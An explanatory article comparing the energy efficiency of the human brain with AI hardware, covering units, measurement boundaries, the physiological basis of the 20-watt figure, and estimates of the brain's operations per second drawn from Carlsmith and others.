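# The energy efficiency of the human brain compared with AI hardware

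## What is being compared when brains and AI are compared on energy?

Energy efficiency is the amount of work a system does per unit of energy. Chip designers, neuroscientists and AI forecasters often compare the human brain with AI hardware on this measure. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which Riaz compared to a lightbulb in *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power*. The world's AI data centres together draw tens of gigawatts, roughly a billion times as much. That ratio doesn't measure efficiency, because the data centres work for a great many people at once and a brain works for one.

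Published comparisons seem to contradict one another. Advait Madhavan, who designs brain-inspired circuits at NIST, the US standards institute, wrote in *Brain-Inspired Computing Can Help Us Create Faster, More Energy-Efficient Devices* that the brain does the equivalent of 10^18 mathematical operations a second on 20 watts. Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, needs 20 million watts to reach the same rate, which would make the brain a million times more efficient. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, calculated that a 20-watt brain uses 6 joules per word when speaking at 200 words a minute, and found that language models on Nvidia's data-centre chips typically used less.

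Both claims could be true, because Madhavan compared energy per operation and Olin-Ammentorp compared energy per word. The energy per word is the energy per operation times the number of operations per word, so a machine that uses more energy per operation can still use less per word if it needs few enough operations. The machines also differ, since Frontier reached its rate on the high-precision arithmetic of scientific simulation, whereas AI chips mostly handle shorter numbers, which take less energy to multiply.

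### The units

Power is the rate at which energy is used. Energy is measured in joules (J) and power in watts (W), with one watt equal to one joule per second. Electricity companies mostly measure energy in watt-hours (Wh). One watt-hour is the energy that one watt delivers in an hour, or 3,600 joules. A television that draws 100 watts uses 100 watt-hours, or 360,000 joules, in an hour. A 20-watt brain takes five hours to use the same amount.

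A comparison in watts alone leaves out time. Madhavan contrasts the tens of thousands of watts used by a program that plays the board game Go with the 20 watts used by a grandmaster's brain. The ratio of joules equals the ratio of watts only if both take the same time to move. If the program takes a hundredth of the grandmaster's time, the ratio of joules is a hundredth of the ratio of watts.

For computers, the usual unit of work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in a form of scientific notation, as digits and an exponent. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. An exaflop is 10^18 FLOP/s, a rate that five machines exceeded in the June 2026 ranking by TOP500 (2026). A watt is one joule per second, so dividing FLOP/s by watts gives FLOP per joule. The Green500 list of TOP500 (2026) ranks supercomputers by this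 measure, in billions of FLOP/s per watt, while they run a standard test called HPL. According to insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025), the French machine KAIROS led the list in November 2025 at 73.28, or about 7 × 10^10 FLOP per joule. Frontier's figure, calculated from Madhavan's numbers, is 5 × 10^10.

A separate test, HPL-MxP, covers the mix of long and short numbers that suits AI. The same chip can score very differently on the two tests, so a figure for FLOP per joule means little unless the length of the numbers is also given. Many AI chips also calculate with whole numbers, and for this work their makers quote trillions of operations per second per watt (TOPS/W).

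An AI model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, together with the rules for calculating with them. Training sets the parameters from data, and inference is running the trained model to get an answer. Both usually happen on accelerators, which are chips specialised for neural network arithmetic. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Olin-Ammentorp took the energy per token of 12 models from ML.Energy, a public benchmark, and doubled it to get energy per word, assuming that a word averages two tokens.

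### Operations, tasks and learning

Comparisons between brains and AI come in three kinds: energy per operation, energy per finished task, and energy to learn.

Energy per operation is a property of the hardware. Engineers can use it to compare two chips regardless of their software, and physicists can use it to measure how far either chip is from the minimum energy that a computing step requires. It doesn't show whether the operations were useful, and a wasteful program on an efficient chip may use more energy than a lean program on an inefficient one. Energy per operation also leaves out the energy used to store and move data. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) used FLOP/s as his measure but warned that it is often not the bottleneck in AI or brain modelling, because arithmetic units sit idle when data reaches them too slowly.

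The operations being compared also differ in kind. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts the brain, AI chips and the physical limit on erasing information in a single table, but cautions that the rows are not strictly comparable. The limit applies to single bits, and one FLOP involves changing many bits. The brain's row has a more basic problem, because the brain does no floating-point arithmetic.

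Brains and AI can be compared on the energy each uses to finish a task, calculated by multiplying power by the time taken. This requires no theory of how the brain works, and it is the comparison that matters to someone deciding whether a person or an AI should do the work. It is valid only for tasks that both can do, and only if the results are equally good, because redoing a wrong answer uses more energy.

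Olin-Ammentorp's accounting is also contestable because it attributes the brain's entire 20 watts to producing words, although a speaker is also seeing, hearing and regulating a heartbeat. He defends this by arguing that those processes are not optional. That seems fair as a measure of the energy needed to keep a speaker's brain running, but it doesn't estimate how much energy the brain uses for language itself. He also concedes that the comparison treats language as a necessary basis for thought, but a person can think for an hour without producing a word.

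On the AI side, the cost of a token depends on how many people are using the chip. The chip has to read the model's parameters from memory at each step, and one reading can serve many requests together, a practice called batching. Olin-Ammentorp approximates the energy per token with b requests in the batch as

(mb + k) / b

where k is the fixed cost of reading the parameters and m is the extra cost of each request. A lone user pays m + k. As the batch grows, the cost per token falls towards m, though each user waits longer for the next token. A person can't hold thirty unrelated conversations at once and has no such discount to collect. So the low figures for language models describe a busy data centre, and the same model serving one person would look much worse.

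The energy used to perform a task once doesn't include the energy used to learn it, which can be far greater. In an example of Carlsmith's, an image-recognition network called ResNet-152 took about 10^10 FLOP to classify an image and about 10^19 to train, a billion times more. Training's share of the total depends on how much the network is used afterwards. If it classifies a billion images, including training doubles the computation per image, while if it classifies only a thousand, training accounts for nearly all of the computation.

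It is hard to say when human learning starts and stops, because the brain has no separate training phase and learns while it acts. Olin-Ammentorp lists human learning on timescales from seconds of instruction through a night's sleep to evolution, and whether to count the energy used in evolution is a matter of choice. A model can also run on thousands of machines after one training run, while every child has to learn from the start. Comparing the energy used for learning can show how much it took to produce one capable system of each kind, but not whether the two learned the same things.

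Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, proposed measuring learning by the bits of structure a system acquires per joule. Their worked example compares two language models from the same family, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, trained on the same 300 billion tokens. The larger model predicts a test text better by 0.46 bits per token, or about 4.5 × 10^8 bits over a billion tokens. They estimate that it took about 4.4 × 10^9 joules more to train, which gives a gain of about 0.1 bits per extra joule. But the billion tokens are an arbitrary choice, and a test ten times longer would have given 1 bit per joule. They themselves call the number convention-dependent. It can rank two models on one test, but comparing them with a person would require an equivalent test record for a human childhood, which nobody has.

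### Where the counting stops

Every energy figure also depends on what it includes. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, call this the measurement boundary. They work at Google, and they measured the energy of the median text prompt to the company's Gemini assistant in May 2025 in two ways. Counting only the active accelerators, in the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres, they got 0.10 Wh. Counting everything they considered relevant across all the data centres, they got 0.24 Wh:

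| What the figure includes | Wh per median prompt |
| --- | --- |
| Active accelerators, average data centre | 0.14 |
| Ordinary processors and memory beside them | 0.06 |
| Spare machines that stand ready | 0.02 |
| Cooling, power conversion and other overhead | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.24 |

The boundary accounts for only part of the gap. Using the average data centre instead of the best ones raises the accelerators' share from 0.10 to 0.14 Wh, and the extra equipment adds the rest. The last row of the table reflects power usage effectiveness, or PUE, which is a facility's total power divided by the power of its computing equipment. Google's average is 1.09, so its buildings add 9% to what the computers draw. The wide figure still leaves out the user's phone, the internet connection and the training of the model.

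For humans, the corresponding choice is between counting only the brain, at 20 watts, and counting the whole body, at about 100. Olin-Ammentorp counts only the brain's energy for speech but the whole body's for learning, because the body may help gather what the brain learns from. Counting the whole body for speech would raise his figure from 6 joules per word to 30. There's a decent case for doing so, since speaking also requires lungs and a tongue. A still wider boundary would include the energy used to provide a person's food, heating and transport.

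It isn't obvious which parts of a human should be compared with which parts of an AI system. The body feeds and cools the brain, much as a data centre feeds and cools its chips, and on that analogy the brain's PUE would be 5. But the body also uses energy for movement and digestion, which have no equivalent in a data centre. Sources also differ on what the 20 watts covers. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* assigns it to the cortex, the brain's outer layer, while Madhavan and Olin-Ammentorp assign it to the whole brain.

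The same question arises with living neurons in a laboratory dish. In *Embodied Neurocomputation*, Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026) connected 26 cultures of such neurons to computers and had the cultures steer a simulated agent towards food. They describe biological networks as needing a fraction of the power of digital ones, but they account separately for the power that keeps the cultures alive and connects them to the computer. Anyone using the cultures as a computer would have to supply that power too.

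As a remedy, Takahashi and Hayashi propose a checklist for anyone who publishes such a comparison. Authors should state which energy flows they include, whether they measured at the wall socket or at a component, how they treat idle power, and how long the work took, but few popular comparisons give all these details.

### Why the brain has no standard operation

Engineers can count a chip's operations because they designed its circuits to perform specific ones, such as multiplying two numbers. But neuroscientists don't agree on which events in the brain are steps in a computation and which are upkeep.

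Researchers usually count the brain's operations at the synapse, the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another. When an electrical pulse, or spike, arrives there, it nudges the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. An artificial network does something similar when it multiplies an input by a stored weight and adds the product to a sum. Because of this similarity, many researchers count one arriving spike as one "synaptic operation". Olin-Ammentorp does this too, though he admits it is reductive. He multiplies 0.7 spikes a second by 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, divides by the brain's power use of 20 watts, and gets 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per joule.

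Estimates of the brain's computation differ in what they count. In Carlsmith's survey, the futurist Ray Kurzweil allows a thousand calculations for each arriving spike to cover activity in the neuron's branches, and the philosopher Paul Thagard counts proteins as processors and arrives at 10^21 calculations a second. Some of the estimates are in bits, some in FLOP and some in undefined "calculations".

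Better instruments might not settle the matter. Carlsmith cites an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502, an old and fully understood microprocessor. Although they could observe and alter any part of it, the methods revealed interesting patterns but did not describe how the chip processes information.

Carlsmith compares the problem to asking how many bricks are "equivalent" to a steel bridge. An engineer can work out how many bricks would be enough for a bridge across the same river. But the question of equivalence has no answer until the person asking says what has to stay the same. He finds at least four things that people might mean by the brain's FLOP/s:

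- what a computer would need to do everything the brain can do, by any method at all, which depends on the best possible algorithms, and nobody knows those;
- what it would need to do so in a brain-like way, which depends on how brain-like is enough;
- what it would need using software that people could realistically find or train, which depends on the future of engineering;
- some looser analogy with the rated speed of a chip, which he thinks either collapses into one of the first two or brings problems of its own.

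The comparison depends heavily on how much of the brain's detail is modeled. Carlsmith reports estimates by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of the computing power needed to emulate a brain, which range from 10^15 FLOP/s for a coarse model of groups of neurons to 10^43 FLOP/s for one that follows single molecules. At 20 watts, the high figure would mean 5 × 10^41 FLOP per joule, but the physical limit at room temperature is about 3.5 × 10^20 bits erased per joule. The high figure therefore only makes sense as the work a conventional computer would have to do to imitate the brain in that much detail, not as a count of steps the brain performs.

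Madhavan's exaflop figure depends on such a choice. When a reader asked him what "equivalent" meant, he called the number a back-of-the-envelope estimate and gave a range of 10^15 to 10^18, the top of which he uses in his article. Using the bottom would reduce the brain's advantage over Frontier from a million-fold to a thousand-fold. His exaflop works out to 5 × 10^16 operations per joule, compared with 5 × 10^13 to 5 × 10^15 in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* and as few as 3.5 × 10^12 in Olin-Ammentorp's count. All three divide by the same 20 watts, so the spread, a factor of about 14,000, comes entirely from what they count as an operation and how many operations they assume.

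## Where does the 20-watt figure come from?

Physiologists measure the brain's power use indirectly, by measuring how fast it uses oxygen or glucose, the blood's main sugar, and converting that rate to watts. This works because the brain gets almost all its energy by burning glucose with oxygen, and the reaction releases a known amount of energy.

### From blood flow to watts

The measurement relies on a principle that the physiologist Adolf Fick set out in 1870. An organ's oxygen use equals the blood flow through it multiplied by the oxygen that each millilitre of blood loses on the way. *Age dependence of brain oxygen metabolism in adults* (2026) applies the principle to brain scans in this form:

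oxygen use = blood flow × oxygen content of arterial blood × fraction extracted

If 50 mL of blood pass through 100 grams of brain each minute, each millilitre carries 0.2 mL of oxygen, and the brain extracts 35% of that oxygen, then those 100 grams use 50 × 0.2 × 0.35 = 3.5 mL of oxygen a minute.

Blood samples give the oxygen content, but the flow is harder to measure because the skull is in the way. According to *Cerebral blood flow changes during aging process and in cognitive disorders*, researchers spent decades studying people with skull defects. Angelo Mosso began this work in the early 1880s, when he recorded the pulsations of a farmer's brain through a large fracture. In the 1940s Seymour Kety and Carl Schmidt found a method that worked on intact skulls. Their subjects breathed a low concentration of nitrous oxide, which dissolves in brain tissue but isn't used as fuel. At first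 the tissue absorbs some of the gas, so the blood leaving the brain holds less of it than the blood entering. The faster the blood flows, the sooner the tissue is saturated and the difference disappears. Kety and Schmidt could therefore calculate the flow from a series of blood samples taken from an artery and the jugular vein, which drains the brain.

*Where Is the Oxygen?* (2025), a review of brain metabolism, quotes Kety's average for healthy men as 3.5 mL of oxygen per 100 grams a minute, or about 50 mL for a whole brain. Burning glucose releases about 20 joules per millilitre of oxygen, which gives

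50 mL per minute × 20 J per mL ÷ 60 seconds per minute ≈ 17 W

Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025), in *The metabolic costs of cognition*, also put the brain's power use at about 17 watts, so the familiar 20 is rounded up. The 20-watt figure covers the whole brain, so *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* overestimates the cortex's power use by assigning 20 watts to the cortex alone.

Kety estimated that the brain accounts for about a fifth of the oxygen the body uses at rest. The whole body would then use 250 mL of oxygen a minute, equivalent to about 83 watts, and the brain's share would be about 17 watts. "20 watts out of 100" is a rounded version of these figures.

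A fifth is a large share for an organ that makes up 2% of the body's weight. Per gram, the brain uses ten times as much energy as muscle, according to *Brain power* (Balasubramanian, 2021). Much of that energy goes into moving ions. A neuron keeps most sodium ions outside its membrane and most potassium ions inside, and it signals by letting some of them through. It then has to pump them back using ATP, the molecule that supplies energy inside cells. In early childhood, when the brain is growing and remodelling its connections, its share can reach half of the body's basic energy needs, according to Jamadar and colleagues.

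Positron emission tomography (PET) later let researchers measure consumption region by region. Researchers most often inject the subject with FDG, a radioactive relative of glucose. Cells take it in and start to break it down, but the process stops after an early step, so the tracer stays in the cells while the scanner detects its radiation. Cells don't process FDG at the same rate as glucose, so researchers correct for the difference with an assumed ratio called the lumped constant. *Quantitative positron emission tomography reveals regional differences in aerobic glycolysis* used a value of 0.8 for its scans of 13 men. A value of 0.9 would have lowered every glucose figure by 11%.

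### Why published figures run from 12 to 20 watts

Many published figures come from a rule of thumb that the brain uses 20% of the body's power, so they depend on the power assumed for the body. Hypertextbook's *Power of a Human Brain* gets 20 watts from a 100-watt body and 23 watts from a diet of 2,400 kilocalories a day, which supplies 116 watts. The higher result applies the 20% share to energy that also fuels a day's movement, but that share holds only for a body at rest.

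At the low end, *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, a 2023 article by Stiefel and Coggan, uses 12 watts. The same 20 percent rule gives 12 watts for a body that uses 60 watts at rest, or about 1,240 kilocalories a day. That resting rate is plausible for a small adult but low for an average one.

Direct measurements vary too. In *Regional cerebral effects of ketone body infusion with 3-hydroxybutyrate in humans*, PET scans of volunteers under normal conditions showed that the brain used 128 micromoles of oxygen per 100 mL of tissue per minute. At that rate, a 1.4 kg brain would need about 13 watts, a quarter less than the figure based on Kety's average. Duffy, Caldwell and colleagues (2025), in *Brain glucose extraction is fixed at 10%*, found that resting blood flow to the brain varied twofold among healthy people, while the fraction of glucose that the brain extracted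 stayed the same. By Fick's multiplication, the brains of people with more blood flow would take up more glucose. They may not use twice the power, though, because the brain doesn't burn all the glucose it takes up.

Kety noticed this incomplete burning himself. Complete combustion uses six molecules of oxygen for each molecule of glucose, but he calculated a ratio of 5.54 for the brain. An estimate that assumes the brain burns all its glucose is therefore about 8% higher than one based on oxygen.

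The brain's exact wattage matters little for comparisons with AI hardware, because the published values differ by less than a factor of two, whereas the estimates of its operations per joule in the previous section differ by a factor of 14,000.

### The extra cost of thinking hard

Jamadar and colleagues reviewed studies of brain metabolism and concluded that goal-directed mental work uses only about 5% more energy than rest. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025) gives the example of an exhausted person watching television after work, whose brain still uses nearly as much energy as it did on the job.

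For a 20-watt brain, 5% is 1 watt. An hour of concentration therefore adds 1 watt-hour, or a little less than one kilocalorie, to the 20 watt-hours the brain would have used anyway.

The increase is small partly because a resting brain is already consolidating memories and doing much else unrelated to any immediate task. PET scans show that glucose use rises in the regions a task engages, but other regions, known as the default mode network, become less active at the same time. Most of the change occurs when a person goes from rest to an easy task, and making the task harder adds little. Jamadar and colleagues also describe a theoretical explanation for the high baseline, in which constant background activity lets neurons respond quickly with little extra energy, while a quieter brain would be slower to respond.

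The 5% is a rough figure, because whole-brain measurements range from no detectable change to a rise of about 10%. Scientific American's *Does Thinking Really Hard Burn More Calories?* points out that most experiments haven't kept volunteers at difficult mental work for several hours, so there is less evidence about a whole day of it.

This makes the energy of a single thought ambiguous. During ten minutes of work on a problem, a person's brain uses about 12,000 joules, but only about 600 of those are above what it would use at rest. Similarly, the 6 joules per word that Olin-Ammentorp calculated for speech would fall to about 0.3 if he counted only the increase over rest.

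The extra 600 joules is the right figure for working out whether thinking uses more food. A comparison with a computer should also include the brain's baseline, the other 11,400 joules or so, because the brain can't think without it. Google's figure for a Gemini prompt similarly included idle machines on standby. The analogy isn't perfect, since an operator can switch off an idle server or give it to another customer, which nobody can do with a resting brain.

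### Signalling and upkeep

Neuroscientists also divide the brain's energy by what the cells do with it. In grey matter, which contains the cell bodies and most of the synapses, Jamadar and colleagues attribute about 70% to signalling. The rest goes to maintaining the voltage across resting membranes and to basic cell maintenance. In white matter, which is mainly long-distance fibres, signalling uses only 18%. Simon Laughlin, a Cambridge neuroscientist interviewed by Richardson (2019) for *Ask an Expert*, gives a similar split for the mouse cortex, with about a quarter used for upkeep.

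These percentages depend on how researchers classify the energy used to maintain the resting voltage. Jamadar and colleagues count it as upkeep, but Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012) count it as part of signalling. In their budget for the cortex, it accounts for 20% of signalling energy, while receptors on the receiving side of synapses account for 50% and impulses for 21%.

### Levy and Calvert's division of the cortex's power

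William Levy and Victoria Calvert of the University of Virginia estimated in *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use* (2021) that the cortex uses 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for communicating the results.

Levy and Calvert's numbers depend on the definitions of communication and computation that Balasubramanian sets out in a commentary on their work. Communication moves information from one place to another without changing it, as the optic nerve does between the eye and the brain, while computation turns inputs into a different output. Levy and Calvert model each neuron as a device that estimates some hidden quantity from the impulses it receives and encodes the estimate in the intervals between its own impulses.

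They then went through the energy-consuming processes in the cortex and assigned each to a category:

- Computation is the cost of pumping ions back out after excitatory inputs have let them into the receiving neuron.
- Communication is mainly the cost of the axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's impulses to others. It includes keeping the axon charged, sending impulses along it, and recycling the small packets of chemical transmitter at its ends.
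- Growing and modifying synapses, which supports learning, takes a further 27% of the cortex's energy.

If these three items make up the whole budget, the cortex uses about 4.9 watts. This is far below 17 or 20 watts because other parts of the brain also use energy, and because Levy and Calvert counted watts of ATP, whereas the usual figures are watts of glucose. Cells lose much of the energy in glucose as heat when they make ATP from it. The 3.5 watts must include white matter, because the cortex's grey matter uses only 3.09 watts of ATP in total, according to *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (2026).

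Levy and Calvert defend their definition by arguing that evolution tends to favour energy-efficient designs. They write a formula for the bits a neuron computes per joule and look for the number of synapses that maximises it. Their approach gives two predictions of how many incoming transmissions it takes to make a neuron fire, 2,500 and 2,000, which are close enough to lend it some support.

But the split between computation and communication is much less certain than the total. An earlier version, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (Levy and Calvert, 2020), put computation at 0.2 watts and communication at a little over 20 times as much. Levy and Calvert halved their estimate for computation within about a year. A narrower definition of computation changes the split far more. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) drew the line inside the neuron and counted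 more of its internal activity as communication. That left 0.002% for computation, compared with about 3% of the combined 3.6 watts in Levy and Calvert's later estimate.

Levy and Calvert's budget is also hard to reconcile with that of Howarth and colleagues, who attribute half of the cortex's signalling energy to receptors on the receiving neuron, where the excitatory currents flow. Much of that energy would seem to count as computation under Levy and Calvert's definition. Different definitions alone can't explain the gap between half and 3%, so the two budgets presumably also rest on different assumptions about how often synapses are active or how much current each one passes.

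A chip's rated power includes the energy it uses to move data around, so it would be a mistake to divide the brain's operations by 0.1 watts and compare the result with a chip. Doing so would make the brain look 200 times more efficient than dividing by 20 watts does. Levy and Calvert's split is more useful for understanding where the brain's energy goes than for comparing the brain with a machine.

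### The brain's 20 watts or the body's 100

Counting the whole body's power instead of the brain's multiplies the human side of any comparison by five, which is more than all the disagreement about the brain's own power. Olin-Ammentorp counts the whole brain's energy toward speech because the brain's other work isn't optional. That reasoning applies equally well to the heart and lungs, since a brain without a blood supply stops working almost at once. Applying it consistently gives 100 watts for speaking as well as for learning.

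It makes sense to compare the brain's 20 watts with the power used by a chip alone, and the body's 100 watts with the power used by a whole data centre. Neither figure includes the energy used to supply a person's food and housing, which can matter when comparing a worker with a machine.

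## How many operations per second does the brain perform?

Nearly all the uncertainty about the brain's operations per joule comes from the number of operations it performs per second. *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a page by the research group AI Impacts, lists published estimates of the computing power needed to replicate what the brain does, which range from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s.

The most thorough attempt to narrow that range is a 2020 study by Carlsmith, a philosopher who consulted more than 30 experts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do any cognitive task a human brain can, given the right software and enough fast memory. He made estimates by adding up the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms, by scaling up from parts of the brain whose tasks computers can already do, and by working from the amount of communication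 between neurons. He also used the minimum energy that physics requires for computing to set an upper limit.

### Counting impulses at synapses

Carlsmith puts the most weight on adding up the brain's mechanisms, which he calls the mechanistic method. It assumes that a process inside a cell matters to the brain's performance only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that reproduces those signals can leave out most of the cell's chemistry. The commonest signal is an impulse arriving at a synapse, so the basic calculation multiplies three numbers:

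| | Low | High |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synapses | 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Impulses arriving at each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per arriving impulse | 1 | 100 |
| Product, in FLOP/s | 10^13 | 10^17 |

Multiplying about 10^11 neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron gives about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. This estimate is uncertain because synapses are visible only under an electron microscope and begin to decay soon after death.

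Many older estimates assumed that neurons fire an average of 10 or 100 times per second. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times per second, but the brain doesn't have enough energy for all of them to do so. Carlsmith relies mainly on a 2003 calculation by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie, who used the energy needed for each impulse to estimate that the cortex can sustain an average of 0.16 impulses per neuron per second. Even with assumptions that all understated the energy per impulse, Lennie got only 0.94. At 1.8 impulses per second, the neurons would need more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Electrode recordings often suggest higher rates, but they may miss neurons that rarely fire, which by one estimate make up more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex.

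By Lennie's argument, neurons that fire more often use more power, so assuming a higher firing rate does not by itself raise the brain's estimated efficiency much.

The third number, the FLOP per impulse, is the most uncertain. It varies by a factor of 100, while the other two each vary by a factor of 10. At the low end, Carlsmith treats an arriving impulse as one addition to the receiving neuron's voltage. An artificial network first has to multiply its input by a weight, but an impulse either arrives or doesn't, so no multiplication is needed. He guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough, since one study found that a synapse's strength holds at least 4.7 bits of information and most other estimates are lower.

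The high end of 100 FLOP allows for more complicated synapses. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allotted 40 FLOP per impulse to model how a synapse's effect builds up and fades over about 20 milliseconds. Carlsmith more than doubled that to leave room for anything left out.

A separate calculation covers how a neuron "decides" whether to fire. Because there are at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, this might seem negligible. But a simulation may have to update every neuron a thousand times a second, whether or not it fires, and that can make up the difference. The cost depends on how much detail the model of a neuron includes:

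| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The simple on-off function in many artificial networks, every 10 ms | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's two-equation model | 13,000 | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley equations for ion flows, without branches | 1.2 million | about 10^17 |
| A seven-layer artificial network for each neuron | 2 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^21 |

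Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin-Huxley equations already contain more detail than the task requires, and he has the impression that a substantial fraction, perhaps most, of the computational neuroscientists with a view on the question would agree. So he again uses a range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. The match with the synapse calculation is weaker support for this range than it seems, because he chose which models to accept at each end.

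### Reasons to think the number is higher

The seven-layer network in the table comes from research on dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its inputs. In simple models, dendrites only carry inputs to the cell body. Real dendrites can also combine inputs on the way and produce their own impulses, and neuroscientists disagree about how much computation this adds.

Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and later a founder of Anthropic, gave one argument that modeling a neuron's branches adds little computation. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs. A model without branches uses 1,000 FLOP to add them up, then applies a nonlinear function, for which Carlsmith allows 10 FLOP, making 1,010 in total. If the neuron instead has ten branches that each add 100 inputs and apply their own function, and the cell body adds the ten results and applies the function once more,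 the total is 1,120, or 11% more. A neuron can't have more such branches than inputs, so on these assumptions the number of operations can't rise by more than about 11 times.

This argument works only if the model computes every input at every time step. Carlsmith's synapse calculation counts operations only when an impulse arrives. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs that each deliver one impulse per second, it receives about one impulse per millisecond, which requires 1 FLOP. If it also has 100 branches that each need an update every millisecond, the branches require hundreds of times more FLOPs than the impulses.

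In 2020, David Beniaguev and colleagues provided the main evidence for a very high figure. They trained artificial neural networks to predict the output of a detailed computer simulation of one cortical neuron, and needed seven layers of 128 channels each to do it accurately. When they removed the effects of NMDA receptors from the simulation, a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. Running the seven-layer network for every neuron in the brain would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

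Carlsmith finds this suggestive but doesn't give it much weight. Beniaguev's group expected that a smaller network might do the same job, and its network had to predict the timing of individual impulses to the millisecond, a precision the brain may not need. Carlsmith also points out that a system that is hard to predict isn't necessarily a powerful computer. A hurricane, for example, can't do the work of the supercomputer that forecasters may need to predict it. As a direct test, Beniaguev's group proposed teaching a single living neuron to recognise handwritten digits, which a network of that size can do. Success would be strong evidence that neurons compute far more than the simple models allow.

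Learning could also raise the total, since a computer that matched the brain would have to learn new tasks as well as perform old ones. In the simplest models of learning, a synapse strengthens or weakens according to the activity on either side of it, which takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the usual way to train AI models, roughly doubles the computation needed to run a network. Many biological changes are also slow. Adult mice, for example, replaced only 3% to 5% of the small spines on their dendrites in two weeks. Carlsmith's best guess is that learning fits within the same 1 to 100 FLOP per impulse, but he calls it one of the largest uncertainties. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to him that the brain may adjust its ion channels as well as its synapses, and there are many more channels than synapses.

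Energy use gives some support to a modest estimate of the computation needed for learning. Lennie attributed more than half of the cortex's energy to ordinary signalling, and Levy and Calvert attributed 27% to growing and modifying synapses. If computation is roughly proportional to energy use, including learning would less than double the total. That assumption is quite uncertain, because a process that uses little energy can still take many FLOP to simulate.

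Timing has a larger effect than either of these. A program that updates every synapse once a millisecond, instead of only when an impulse arrives, performs 10^17 to 10^18 updates a second. That is 1,000 to 10,000 times the number of arriving impulses, and each update may take several FLOP. Whether this is necessary depends partly on whether the brain uses the exact timing of impulses or just their average rate. Barn owls use tiny differences in timing to locate sounds, so precise timing matters in some circuits. But in one large simulation, a single added impulse completely reorganised the network's firing within half a second. Real brains keep working despite constant noise like this, which suggests that they don't usually depend on such precision. Carlsmith guesses that average rates are enough in many circuits but not all.

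The brain also has slower signals, which he expects to add little. Neuropeptides are signalling molecules that drift between cells and often act on whole groups of them, and a nerve ending may have to fire several hundred times to release one packet. Glia, the brain's other main type of cell, can also influence neurons, but many of their responses take seconds.

### Reasons to think the number is lower

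Some neural circuits seem to do simple jobs with complicated parts. In the stomachs of crabs and related animals, about 30 neurons produce the rhythms that control the muscles. Researchers simulated millions of versions of a three-neuron part of this circuit and found that very different synapse strengths could produce nearly the same rhythm. A computer might match the circuit's output without copying each synapse. In locusts, one neuron that helps the insect avoid collisions appears to use ion flows to carry out a logarithm, a multiplication and an addition. A program could do these operations directly, without simulating the ions.

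Carlsmith's summary of the longer study, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), lists further reasons for a lower number. Many neurons are noisy or duplicate one another's activity. Evolution had to build on existing designs, within tight limits on volume and energy, so better designs may exist. The mechanistic method would also overestimate a computer chip's performance, because simulating all of the chip's components takes far more FLOP/s than the chip delivers.

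Overall he finds the arguments for lower numbers stronger, though he cautions that it's easier to show some amount of computing is enough than to show it is necessary. He also warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures. The roundworm *C. elegans* is a good reason for caution. It has only 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet in 2020 nobody had a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. A shortage of computing power doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle, so the failure is better evidence of how little anyone understood neurons than of how many FLOP/s they need.

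### Scaling up from the eye and the visual cortex

The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose job a computer can do, measures how many FLOP/s the computer needs, and scales that figure up to the whole brain. The retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, is a natural choice because researchers can measure both the light that enters it and the impulses that leave it.

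The roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that the retina detects edges and motion, and estimated that a computer could do this with 10^9 calculations a second. The brain is 1,000 to a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Multiplying Moravec's estimate by these factors gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations a second for the brain. But the retina does more than Moravec assumed. For example, it can anticipate motion and signal that something expected has failed to appear.

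Deep neural networks predict the retina's output on natural images better than several simpler models do, but Carlsmith estimates that they would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s to cover the whole retina. Scaling up by the same factors gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain. Even before scaling, the network estimate for the retina is at least 10,000 times Moravec's. Some of that gap reflects what Moravec left out, but some may be unnecessary computation, since nobody has shown that the networks need to be so large. The retina may also not be representative of the rest of the brain, because it is more specialised and changes less with experience.

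Carlsmith estimated the brain's computation by comparing the visual cortex with EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories using about 10^9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so the network would need about 10^10 FLOP/s to match them. The visual cortex has roughly 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, so scaling up to the whole brain gives 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s.

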